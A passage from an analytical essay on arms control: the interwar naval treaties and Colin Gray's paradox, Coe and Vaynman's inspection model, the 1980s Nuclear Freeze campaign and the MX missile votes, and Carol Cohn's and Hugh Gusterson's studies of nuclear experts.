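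In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 capital ships, some in service and some half built. Few people had expected a proposal of that size. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, a paper from Gray's own institute, notes that the prospects for arms control had seemed slight. The treaty of February 1922 kept most of Hughes's plan and stopped the construction of capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. It set these limits in tons:

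| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio of American, British and Japanese capital ships was therefore 5:5:3. Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50% stronger than the defender. With 70%, Japan would face a fleet 43% larger than its own, which it thought it could beat, but with 60% it would face one 67% larger. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to, so Hughes held out for it.

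In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. A fleet needs bases near where it fights, and Gray argued that this clause guaranteed Japan superiority there despite the ratio.

That argument is hard to reconcile with the paradox. If the clause gave Japan control of the western Pacific, the treaty was both possible and very important, though harmful to the United States. Gray's evidence here instead supports the criticism that democracies negotiate badly. It fits better with Maurer's point in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments sign agreements partly to gain an advantage.

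### Cruisers and the treaty navy

The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller warship used for scouting and for protecting or attacking trade, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a country could have. Most light cruisers built during the First World War were half that size or smaller and had 6-inch guns. All five navies now began building cruisers at or close to the maximum.

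The treaty's cruiser limit is the best-known example of a ceiling that became a target, and of competition moving to a weapon whose numbers an agreement did not limit. But Britain already had several cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, and the negotiators set the limit high enough to let it keep them. Some navies would probably have built larger cruisers anyway, but the limit gave them all the same size to aim for.

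In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva but failed to agree on limits for cruisers. In the main dispute, Britain said it needed 70 cruisers, many of them small, to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones. War between the two was very unlikely, so by Gray's reasoning agreement should have been easy, but friendly relations were not enough to overcome their navies' different needs.

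The 1930 London Naval Treaty limited cruisers with 8-inch guns to 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan. It counted ships with guns of 6.1 inches or less separately, so Japan and the United States designed large cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches. Japan later refitted its ships with 8-inch guns.

During the 1920s Congress paid for few new ships, and by 1933 the American fleet was well below its treaty limits while Japan had built almost to its own. The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 authorized the United States to build its navy up to the limits of the Washington and London treaties, which meant about 100 new warships. The Navy made one of them, the carrier Wasp, unusually small to fit within the carrier tonnage the United States had left under the treaties.

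Gray described two opposite charges against arms control, that it lulls democracies into neglecting their defences and that it legitimizes modernization. He thought the second had some basis, since an arms control process had provided powerful arguments against unilateral cuts. The naval treaties fit both charges at different times. In the 1920s they made it easier for Congress to spend little, though it had wanted to cut naval spending before the conference met. In 1934 they gave supporters of a larger navy a respectable target. Congress had other reasons to build, including Japan's conquest of Manchuria and the need for jobs in the Depression, so the treaties probably influenced the size of the programme more than the decision to build.

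### Japan's exit

Many Japanese naval officers resented the 5:5:3 ratio and thought the London treaty made it worse. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted the treaty over the naval staff's objections. Hamaguchi died the following year. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, and Japan announced its withdrawal from the League of Nations in 1933. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. It walked out of a second London conference in January 1936 after the other powers refused it naval equality.

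Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that March, but it limited only the size of ships and guns, and the older limits on numbers ended that December. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The old limit had been 35,000 tons.

In June 1935 Britain made a separate agreement with Germany that allowed it a navy of up to 35% of the British navy's tonnage, with a higher share for submarines. The peace treaty of 1919 had forbidden Germany to have submarines and allowed it only a small surface fleet. The 1935 agreement is a much clearer case of legitimation than the Washington treaty, because it made legal a fleet that had been illegal. Hitler renounced it in April 1939, when his navy was still far smaller than the agreement allowed.

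The end of the naval treaties supports Gray, who wrote that states sliding towards war discard their legal limits, as Japan and Germany did. The beginning also supports him to some extent, because the Washington conference produced a political settlement along with the naval limits. One treaty replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which had worried the Americans, and another set rules for competition in China. In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman distinguishes this combination of force limits and political settlement from purely technical limits on weapons.

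But negotiating a settlement alongside the limits is different from having good relations beforehand. In 1922 the American and Japanese navies were both planning for war with each other. The treaty scrapped ships that both governments had approved before the talks began. Judged against earlier force plans, this is unusually good evidence of restraint, though budget cuts might have eliminated some of those ships anyway. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) judged the treaties largely beneficial to the United States, contrary to the prevailing view among American naval leaders that they had been a disaster.

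The resentment in Japan also counts against Gray's claim that agreements merely register the state of relations. The ratio became a grievance that helped the treaty's opponents in the Japanese navy, so the treaty did affect politics, though for the worse. The grievance probably contributed less to the break than Japan's ambitions in China did. *Factors Affecting Arms Control, 1919-39* warns that drawing general lessons from the interwar agreements is risky because they differed from one another.

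### Is there a middle band?

Gray's argument shows that agreement becomes both harder and more useful as hostility rises, but not that it always becomes impossible before it becomes useful. Suppose hostility runs from 0 to 10, two states can agree on a certain limit when hostility is below 6, and the limit is worth having when hostility is above 3. Between 3 and 6, the limit is both possible and useful. The paradox holds only if the thresholds are reversed, so that agreement becomes impossible above 3 and useful only above 6.

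The five steps don't determine which of those two numbers is larger, and the numbers will differ between agreements. Gray wrote in 1989 that states fail to get help from arms control "roughly to the degree" that they need it. On that view, moderately hostile states can get some of the help they need.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a simple test of Gray's paradox. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two governments took hours to transmit and decode. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teletype link, and both used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The link was cheap, gave neither side an advantage and was most valuable when the two governments distrusted each other most. It was therefore possible and useful at many levels of hostility.

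Gray could reply that the hotline limited no weapons. His 1989 paper applied the paradox to "thoroughgoing measures of arms control or disarmament", and the hotline was not one. This reply defends the paradox by narrowing it, so that it no longer covers agreements to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, which are much of what Schelling and Halperin meant by arms control.

The Washington treaty is a harder case for Gray because it scrapped the most powerful weapons of its day. War between the United States and Japan was not close in 1922, so the treaty came when it was least needed to prevent war. But if arms control is also meant to save money and avoid an embittering arms race, three countries needed the treaty at once. Trachtenberg writes that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control agreements with Britain or France. Yet it signed one with both in 1922, because it and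 Britain were about to spend heavily on battleships to outbuild a country neither expected to fight.

Other agreements also seem to fall in the middle band. The 1963 test ban ended American and Soviet atmospheric tests less than a year after the Cuban crisis, and the 1972 treaty on missile defences stayed in force through the hostile early 1980s. Relations had thawed by 1963 and 1972, as a defender of Gray could point out, but the rivals were still aiming thousands of warheads at each other. If signing an agreement is the only evidence that two states were friendly enough to sign it, no agreement could ever count against the paradox. Testing the paradox requires a measure of hostility that does not depend on the agreements themselves, and Gray did not supply one.

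### Inspection as the obstacle

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives a different reason why rivals seldom agree. It starts from the same puzzle as Gray's second step. An arms race is expensive, so both sides would do better to agree on the outcome it would produce and save the money. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating, a common explanation, is not enough to explain why they don't, because a state can prove it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect it. But inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating may also see how to attack it.

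Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the watched state keeps an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of the agreement, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying to build them. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

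This example uses hypothetical values of 20 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k. A battleship takes years to build, so λ might be 0.05, and the watching state would need only about a 5% chance of detecting an attempt in each period. For a weapon that a state can produce quickly, with λ at 0.3, it would need about a 79% chance.

If spies and satellites can provide that level of detection, the two sides can agree without inspections. If they cannot, the watched state must let inspectors in, but the inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or outbuild its rival than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible when catching cheating requires more inspection than is safe.

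This explains why the interwar powers limited ships but not armies or air forces. The British Admiralty told the cabinet in 1932 that inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes was unnecessary because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Armies and air forces were harder to monitor because conscription allowed a country to expand its army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers.

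France wanted inspections in any agreement on land or air forces. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want France to learn how little help it could give against Germany. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

The same problem recurred in Iraq in the 1990s. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors mainly because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspections broad enough to prove that he had no banned weapons would have helped it do so by giving access to his palaces and security service. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, adds that combining monitoring with security is harder for states with relatively small nuclear forces. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* applies the same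 reasoning to checks on AI.

Coe and Vaynman partly explain Gray's paradox. The more hostile two states are, the more dangerous it is for either to admit the other's inspectors. But their account implies that better monitoring can make agreement possible even when hostility stays the same, a possibility Gray's account leaves little room for. Their best example is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. Talks failed between 1980 and 1983, when the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere". In the second round, American negotiators proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

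The treaty does not settle the argument, because Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders decided their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military secrets. Gray might have expected to see a less suspicious leadership like this before an agreement.

The naval treaties show a second limit to their theory. Battleships were as easy to count in 1936 as in 1922, so a failure of monitoring cannot explain why Japan left. The model also assumes that the watching state can reward compliance with better terms on the issues in dispute. In practice this means political concessions, which Gray thought hostile states would not make. The evidence suggests that monitoring explains more than political relations do about which weapons rivals can limit, but less about how long the limits last.

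### The restatements of 2025 and 2026

The National Institute for Public Policy has revived Gray's argument now that the United States faces both Russia and China. In February 2026 it issued eight of his papers, previously unpublished or little circulated, as *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*. Trachtenberg argued in June 2025 that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while Moscow and Beijing want to replace it, so the three do not mean the same thing by "stability". He accepts military contacts and open lines of communication but warns against turning them into negotiations. His position is close to the narrower version of the paradox, which allows for the hotline.

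Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) lists five American assumptions she considers mistaken, including the beliefs that negotiations improve relations, that rivals stop arming when the United States does, and that they will keep their agreements. On the interwar years, she quotes the American diplomat George Kennan, who thought it pointless to expect disarmament from European powers that had not resolved their political differences.

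Kennan was writing about the League of Nations talks on general disarmament, which produced no agreement, so his remark is of little use for judging the naval talks, which did. Dodge also claims that Germany built well over the tonnage the Washington agreements allowed, but Germany never signed them. She quotes Winston Churchill's complaint in 1932 that disarmament conferences had increased suspicion between nations. If he was right, negotiations can change relations between nations as well as reflect them.

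Dodge nevertheless proposes ways to improve arms control. She recommends that American negotiators begin by studying a rival's political aims, that a separate "red team" challenge their assumptions, and that Congress ask in advance what the government will do about violations. She thinks the United States would be better off without arms control unless it makes such changes. Her advice makes sense only if some useful agreements with hostile states are possible. Her firmer claim is that such states will not limit weapons that serve their most important goals. That claim is more plausible than Gray's paradox, and it is consistent with their giving up weapons they value less than a limit on their rival.

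Supporters of arms control reply mainly that limits make a rival easier to predict. Trachtenberg quotes several of them in order to disagree. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the New START treaty with Russia, proposes separate talks with Russia and China. Lawrence Korb and Stephen Cimbala argue that without dialogue, the United States and Russia will know less about each other's weapons and so will build forces they do not need. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences credits past treaties, including the 1987 missile treaty, with stabilizing the competition between East and West.

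This answers Gray's complaint that SALT only recorded the existing balance. A government with a reliable record of what a rival has, and will have in five years, can avoid planning for the worst case. Gray himself thought the idea "not wholly without merit", though he doubted that Moscow would comply consistently. The argument holds only while both sides keep to the limits, and Japan's conduct after 1934 shows how quickly compliance can end.

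According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. That would help explain agreements like the one with Gorbachev without requiring the hostility to end first.

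## The Nuclear Freeze campaign

In April 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. She thought a complete halt was simple enough for both countries to accept, whereas Gray thought such hostile rivals could not agree on anything important. Forsberg's proposal became the programme of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, and Congress and President Reagan responded largely with arms control.

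Forsberg had learned about arms control at SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that Myrdal once headed, where she started as a typist. According to a book extract published by Macmillan, she discovered there that the talks on a complete test ban had failed over the number of inspections, and wondered why the two sides had not split the difference. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Lawrence Wittner describes a speech she gave in December 1979 to peace groups that were already demanding that the United States stop making nuclear weapons. She told them that most Americans would agree if the demand applied to the Soviet Union as well.

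### What the freeze would have stopped

According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, Forsberg's version would have ended nuclear tests, warhead assembly, and the production of uranium and plutonium for warheads. It would also have ended the testing and production of missiles that carry them. Each country could still have repaired its weapons, replaced worn-out missiles and aircraft with others of the same type, and replaced submarines one for one with new ones that carried existing missiles. Negotiations on reductions would have followed.

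Like Gerard Smith, the campaign worried that partial limits divert the arms race, both into weapons that a treaty leaves out and into new weapons that fit within its ceilings. SALT II would have allowed the MX, a missile with ten warheads accurate enough to destroy silos. It would also have allowed the Trident II, a more accurate submarine missile, and it did not cover the Pershing II missiles that NATO planned to put in West Germany. Forsberg expected the Soviet Union to match these weapons, which would give both sides more reason to strike first in a crisis. A ban on missile tests would prevent this, because neither government would trust a new missile that it had never flown.

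Forsberg therefore worried about the same kinds of weapon as Schelling, but Schelling wanted to block the dangerous ones and encourage the safer ones, while the freeze would have blocked both. The freeze would also have cut into weapons programmes far more than SALT did. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) calculated that a freeze would affect at least $14.5 billion of the $23.1 billion Reagan had requested for strategic forces in 1983, or about 63%.

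### From town meetings to Congress

Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984 that left electoral politics until last. Supporters in western Massachusetts nevertheless put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities Reagan carried in the presidential election that day.

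Reagan's first year in office did much to spread the campaign. He began the largest peacetime military buildup in American history, and members of his administration talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June demonstrators filled Central Park in New York. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million, though another estimate is 750,000. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in all but Arizona. Together with local ballots, these votes covered about a third of the American electorate.

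In polls from 1982 and 1983, an average of about 72% favoured a freeze and 20% opposed it. The freeze won by only 52% to 48% in California, where both sides advertised heavily and Reagan's officials campaigned against it, so some of the national support was probably shallow.

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in Congress in March 1982. The nonbinding resolution asked the American and Soviet governments only to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. In *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, a review of Maar's later book on the movement, Cortright (2022) writes that the campaign had wanted several more years of local organizing before going to Congress, but had little choice except to go along.

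On 5 August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace an immediate freeze with cuts to equal levels followed by a freeze, a sequence Reagan had endorsed. That order allowed new weapons to go ahead while the two governments negotiated the cuts. On 4 May 1983 the House voted 278 to 149 for a resolution that put the freeze first, but opponents had added so many amendments that they claimed victory too. One amendment would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. The Senate set the freeze aside by 58 to 40 on 31 October.

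### The specialists' objections

Leading supporters of SALT were split over the freeze, and some endorsed it only to press Reagan to negotiate. In 1983 a group of Harvard scholars published *Living with Nuclear Weapons*, which argued for a middle course. According to TIME's *Cooling Off the Nuclear Debate*, its theme was that a less than dramatic change in the nuclear balance might be the best and most feasible way to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The law professor Abram Chayes told The Harvard Crimson that the book was "lucid and fair". Everett Mendelsohn, a historian of science who favoured disarmament, complained that it gave Harvard's approval to the language of nuclear strategy.

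The specialists mainly worried that a freeze would preserve the wrong forces. Reagan said the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" that a freeze would make permanent. Supporters replied that the two sides were roughly equal, since the Soviets had more and larger land-based missiles while the Americans had more warheads and bombers. Lowenthal and Freedman also list advantages on both sides, which fits rough equality better than Soviet superiority.

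SALT's supporters had a better argument, which did not depend on which side was ahead. Many missiles on both sides were in silos that the other side could destroy. A freeze would keep those missiles and prohibit replacements that were harder to attack, such as Midgetman, a proposed American mobile missile with one warhead. The campaign answered that submarines and bombers could still retaliate, and that without test flights both sides would gradually lose confidence in their ability to destroy silos.

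Later American decisions support the campaign's case. The United States cancelled Midgetman in 1992 without deploying it, but it put 50 MX missiles in silos from 1986 and sent the Trident II to sea in 1990. The Soviet record supports the critics, because from 1985 Moscow deployed a mobile single-warhead missile that a freeze would have stopped.

A freeze would have been harder to verify than SALT, because satellites cannot see inside factories. Some aircraft and cruise missiles could also carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. In her 1982 article *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that the freeze would be easier to check because it was so broad. Under a treaty with quotas, inspectors have to decide whether a new missile exceeds the limit, whereas under a complete freeze almost any new missile is a violation. Her proposal weakened this argument by allowing worn-out weapons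 to be replaced, which would have kept some factories open.

Supporters added that small violations would hardly matter, since each side had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads. A secret factory making 100 a year would take five years to enlarge an arsenal by about 2%. This argument is strong, and Coe and Vaynman's model supports it, because an agreement needs less inspection when a cheater has less to gain. But critics doubted that either government would accept even the inspections the campaign considered reasonable. When the Soviet Union proposed a freeze at the United Nations in October 1983, it offered to rely on satellites and an existing joint commission, with other measures only "if necessary".

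Administration officials also argued that Moscow would have little reason to accept cuts if Congress had already stopped new American weapons. Soviet leaders could appeal to the American public but faced no similar pressure themselves. The campaign replied that weapons built as bargaining chips waste money and make reductions harder. The intermediate-range missiles that the United States began deploying in Europe in late 1983 support the officials' argument, because the 1987 treaty eliminated them along with a larger number of Soviet missiles. The United States won no comparable concession for the MX in the 1980s.

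### The build-down and the MX bargain

In 1983 several senators proposed a "build-down", in which each side would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. The proposal met the public demand for reductions, but arsenals would shrink only as new weapons were deployed. If the United States had deployed 100 MX missiles, with 1,000 warheads, it would have had to retire 2,000 older ones, leaving it with 1,000 fewer warheads but a greater ability to destroy Soviet silos.

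The MX missile shows more directly how promises of arms control helped a weapon win funding. Its supporters had not found a safe place to put it, and in March 1982 a Senate subcommittee voted 9 to 0 against paying to build it and put it in silos until the administration chose a suitable way to base it. That December the House removed the production money. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the freeze movement with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history, though Congress had only delayed the money.

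Reagan then appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general who had been Ford's national security adviser. In April 1983 it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos after all, developing Midgetman, and basing future arms control on warheads instead of launchers. A group of moderate Democrats, including Representatives Les Aspin, Albert Gore and Norman Dicks, were willing to vote for the MX if Reagan took arms control more seriously. In May Reagan promised them and a group of senators that he would review his negotiating position in light of the report, and he told the senators he would also consider a build-down. The House released the money for MX development less than three weeks after it passed the freeze resolution.

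| House vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982: replace an immediate freeze with reductions first | 204 | 202 |
| 7 December 1982: remove money for MX production | 245 | 176 |
| 4 May 1983: pass the amended freeze resolution | 278 | 149 |
| 24 May 1983: release money for MX development and flight tests | 239 | 186 |
| 20 July 1983: remove money for MX production | 207 | 220 |

At least 82 of the House's 435 members voted for both the freeze and the MX that May (278 + 239 − 435). The 1982 elections do not explain the House's reversal on the missile, because the Democrats had gained 26 seats. Reagan's promises were probably not the only reason for it, since the Scowcroft report also gave members a military argument for the MX. But the report recommended basing the missile in silos, which the Senate subcommittee had refused to fund a year earlier.

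In 1983 legislators funded a weapon in return for promises about an agreement that had not yet been reached, whereas in 1963 and 1972 military leaders had obtained weapons programmes in return for supporting agreements that governments had already signed. The 1983 bargain did little for arms control. In October Reagan added a version of the build-down to the American proposal, but in December, after American missiles began arriving in Europe, the Soviet delegation ended the round of strategic talks without agreeing on a date to resume.

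The MX programme still ended up much smaller than planned. Carter had wanted 200 missiles and Reagan 100, but in 1985 Congress limited deployment in silos to 50, which meant 1,500 fewer warheads than under Carter's plan. Cortright gives part of the credit to the Campaign to Stop the MX, which ran alongside the freeze. The 1983 bargain probably saved the missile from cancellation, but it did not end opposition in Congress.

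The freeze campaign tried to make Congress's budget votes match its resolutions. In December 1983 its national conference decided to ask Congress to withhold money for testing nuclear warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, provided the Soviet Union also stopped. Members of Congress could no longer endorse the freeze while voting for the MX missile, and congressional support shrank, according to the National Academies.

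### Pressure on Reagan

Reagan's staff took the campaign seriously. Wittner quotes David Gergen, the White House communications director, who recalled a widespread view that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led an interdepartmental group that organized speeches against the freeze. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He proposed strategic arms reductions on 9 May, and talks opened on 29 June.

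Wittner concludes that the campaign forced Reagan to change his policy. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf likewise argued in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest had helped push American governments into arms talks through elections, allies in Congress and ideas that officials adopted.

The dates support the view that the campaign influenced the timing and tone of Reagan's policy, but they do not show that it started the talks. Negotiations on intermediate-range missiles began in November 1981, four months before the freeze resolution. According to Wittner's account for the History News Network, Reagan recalled that Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted early talks partly because of growing support for unilateral disarmament in West Germany and other European countries. The administration also announced the strategic talks in autumn 1981, but did not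 set out a proposal until May 1982.

The campaign also had little influence on Reagan's opening offer. He proposed to cut ballistic missile warheads by at least a third, to about 5,000 on each side, with no more than half on land-based missiles. The Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land-based missiles, so it would have had to restructure its forces much more than the United States. Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who writes that most observers saw the proposal as an attempt to stall arms control.

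Maar's documents also show officials planning to absorb the movement. James Cicconi, a White House aide, argued that the administration would not succeed in "co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement" unless it adopted "freeze language". In July 1982 the physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan recommending missile defence as "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. Reagan announced his Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop such defences, in March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze. Teller's letter does not prove that Reagan acted to counter the movement, and Maar acknowledges that the idea of a shield fitted Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. But the initiative did let Reagan promise protection from nuclear war without halting any weapons programme. A retrospective published by the Foreign Policy Association concludes that Reagan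 "neatly took the wind out of the sails of the peace movement" by embracing disarmament.

Maar thinks the campaign was effective but that politicians weakened it by adopting its language without its commitments. He counts David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) among the works that present the campaign as influential, although Meyer also shows how the movement lost force as conventional politics took up its cause. Maar lists J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson among the scholars who doubt its influence.

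The two views are compatible, because the White House could fear the movement and still respond with less than a freeze. Reagan offered talks and a change of tone, but kept most of his weapons programmes. Public pressure declined before the superpowers had signed anything, so the prospect of an agreement may have helped to demobilize the movement. Other events also hurt it. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, media coverage fell after that year, and Reagan defeated Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, in 1984. Cortright thinks accounts of the movement's decline are exaggerated, since membership of SANE, an older disarmament group, continued to rise. SANE and the Freeze campaign merged in 1987.

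Wittner also credits the movement with a longer-term success. Mikhail Gorbachev often met Western campaigners and said that his policy drew on their ideas. Wittner says that the superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, but this is too strong, because the United States was still deploying the Trident II. When he presented his broader argument at the Wilson Center, the historian David Patterson and the retired arms negotiator Stan Riveles broadly agreed with it but disputed important points. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason for new weapons, whatever the campaigners had done.

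Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests for 18 months from August 1985, but the United States did not reciprocate. Campaigners kept asking Congress to cut off money for American tests, and in 1992 Congress voted to suspend testing for nine months. President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure but signed the spending bill that contained it, and his successor, Bill Clinton, extended the pause. Unlike the House's freeze resolution, this law stopped an activity that the weapons laboratories wanted to continue.

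## Carol Cohn and the language of defence intellectuals

Many arms control specialists objected to the nuclear freeze because it would have preserved the wrong missiles. The American social scientist Carol Cohn wanted to understand how decent, intelligent people came to discuss nuclear weapons in such terms. In the summer of 1984 she attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, strategy and arms control, one of ten women among the 48 college teachers there. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians, almost all of them men, who moved between universities, think tanks and government and supplied the theory behind American nuclear strategy. Cohn then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, which she did not name.

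In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) describes her method as participant observation, which means joining a group to study it. She went to lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. She also treated changes in her own thinking as evidence.

### What Cohn heard

The analysts called dead civilians "collateral damage" and attacks on cities "countervalue attacks". A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Some of the vocabulary was domestic. Crews on Trident submarines called the missile compartment "the Christmas tree farm", and the pattern in which one missile's warheads landed was its "footprint". Much of it was sexual. One lecturer explained that "to disarm is to get rid of all your stuff", and an officer on a submarine invited the visitors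 to "pat the missile".

Cohn warned against inferring the men's motives from this imagery, because it came from the wider culture. She concluded that it made the weapons seem familiar and manageable, which let the people who used it plan nuclear war without picturing the results. She coined "technostrategic" to describe the analysts' language and the thinking behind it, because strategists seemed to change their ideas in response to new technology more than to politics, and because they relied on technical methods such as game theory and mathematical modelling.

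Cohn liked many of the men. In *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, a shorter version for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she wrote that most were good people, that many had liberal inclinations, and that their work could contradict their reasons for doing it.

### Weapons as the point of reference

At first Cohn asked her questions in plain English. However well informed the questions were, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to phrases such as "escalation dominance", they gave her long and serious answers. But in this language she found it hard to say what she thought. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist, and the nearest expert term, "strategic stability", referred only to a balance of weapons. She noticed that she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

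Cohn decided that blunter words would not have solved the problem, because the theory itself was about weapons. Her best example comes from a 1985 article by the columnist Charles Krauthammer. He imagined a "regime A" in which both superpowers had only single-warhead missiles and no missile defences. An attacker would need about two warheads to destroy one silo, so a first strike would use up the attacker's missiles faster than the enemy's. Krauthammer wrote that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed".

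Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles. The attacker fires all of its missiles at 500 of the victim's silos and destroys them. The attacker now has no missiles and the victim has 500, so by this count the attacker has lost. But a thousand nuclear bombs have exploded in the victim's country, each probably 10 to 100 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the attacker's country is untouched. The count would be the same whether the silos were in a desert or next to a city.

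Krauthammer could fairly reply that he was describing a reason not to attack. On this view, counting missiles protects people, because if neither government sees any gain in striking first, neither will strike and nobody dies. Cohn's better objection was to the idea of an "incentive". Analysts said that missiles with several warheads gave each side an incentive to strike first. But a government would start a nuclear war for some political purpose, and having more missiles left at the end is not one. Someone who counts only missiles will see great danger in a vulnerable silo, even if the country that owns it has submarines that could still destroy the attacker's cities. That person may then ask for a new weapon to remove the danger.

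Cohn wrote that experts learned to look for a "minimally destabilizing basing mode" when they might have tried to stop a weapon altogether. The dispute over the MX missile fits her description, since the Senate subcommittee that withheld money for it in 1982 objected to where it would be based.

She saw the same limits in arms control. Even proposals she thought far better than the usual ones shared the usual assumptions that the superpowers would always be in conflict, that some nuclear deterrent was desirable, and that the task was to manage the arms race. The founders of arms control had chosen to set disarmament aside as a separate goal. Cohn thought that people who learned the experts' language gradually stopped asking about disarmament. In this version of the legitimation charge, shared vocabulary makes weapons acceptable even without a treaty.

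Fluency in the language of defence intellectuals may make it harder to question the existence of nuclear weapons, but it does not prevent people from doing so. Alva Myrdal and Randall Forsberg both mastered the technical side of arms control and went on to challenge it, and Cohn herself learned the language before writing her article.

### Gusterson at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco, studied nuclear weapons designers. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he debated a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designed the MX warhead, and was so impressed by the man's belief in his work that he moved to Livermore in 1987 to begin fieldwork. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) puts his time there at two and a half years. His book *Nuclear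 Rites* (1996) came out of this fieldwork.

Three-quarters of the weapons scientists were active Christians, and a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War and Reagan's policies. They did not fear the weapons they made. Many had come because the laboratory offered well-funded research without a university's competition for grants and tenure. Gusterson described secrecy, security clearance and nuclear tests as rituals of initiation that turned newcomers into weapons scientists. In a passage the Los Alamos Study Group reproduced, he wrote that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements".

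His account supports Cohn's claim that joining such a community changes people, though he gives careers and secrecy more weight than words. It also shows that people with the same training can disagree about policy. In the debate over a complete test ban, older Livermore scientists thought they had to explode bombs to test them, while younger ones believed simulation could replace some of the explosions.

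Neither study can fully separate a community's effect on its members from who chooses to join it. Donald King, an administrator who left the laboratory for the anti-nuclear movement, told Gusterson that most employees had needed a job and taken a well-paid one without giving its morality much thought. Students who sign up for a defence programme may accept nuclear deterrence before they learn any jargon.

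### Who may hold which weapons

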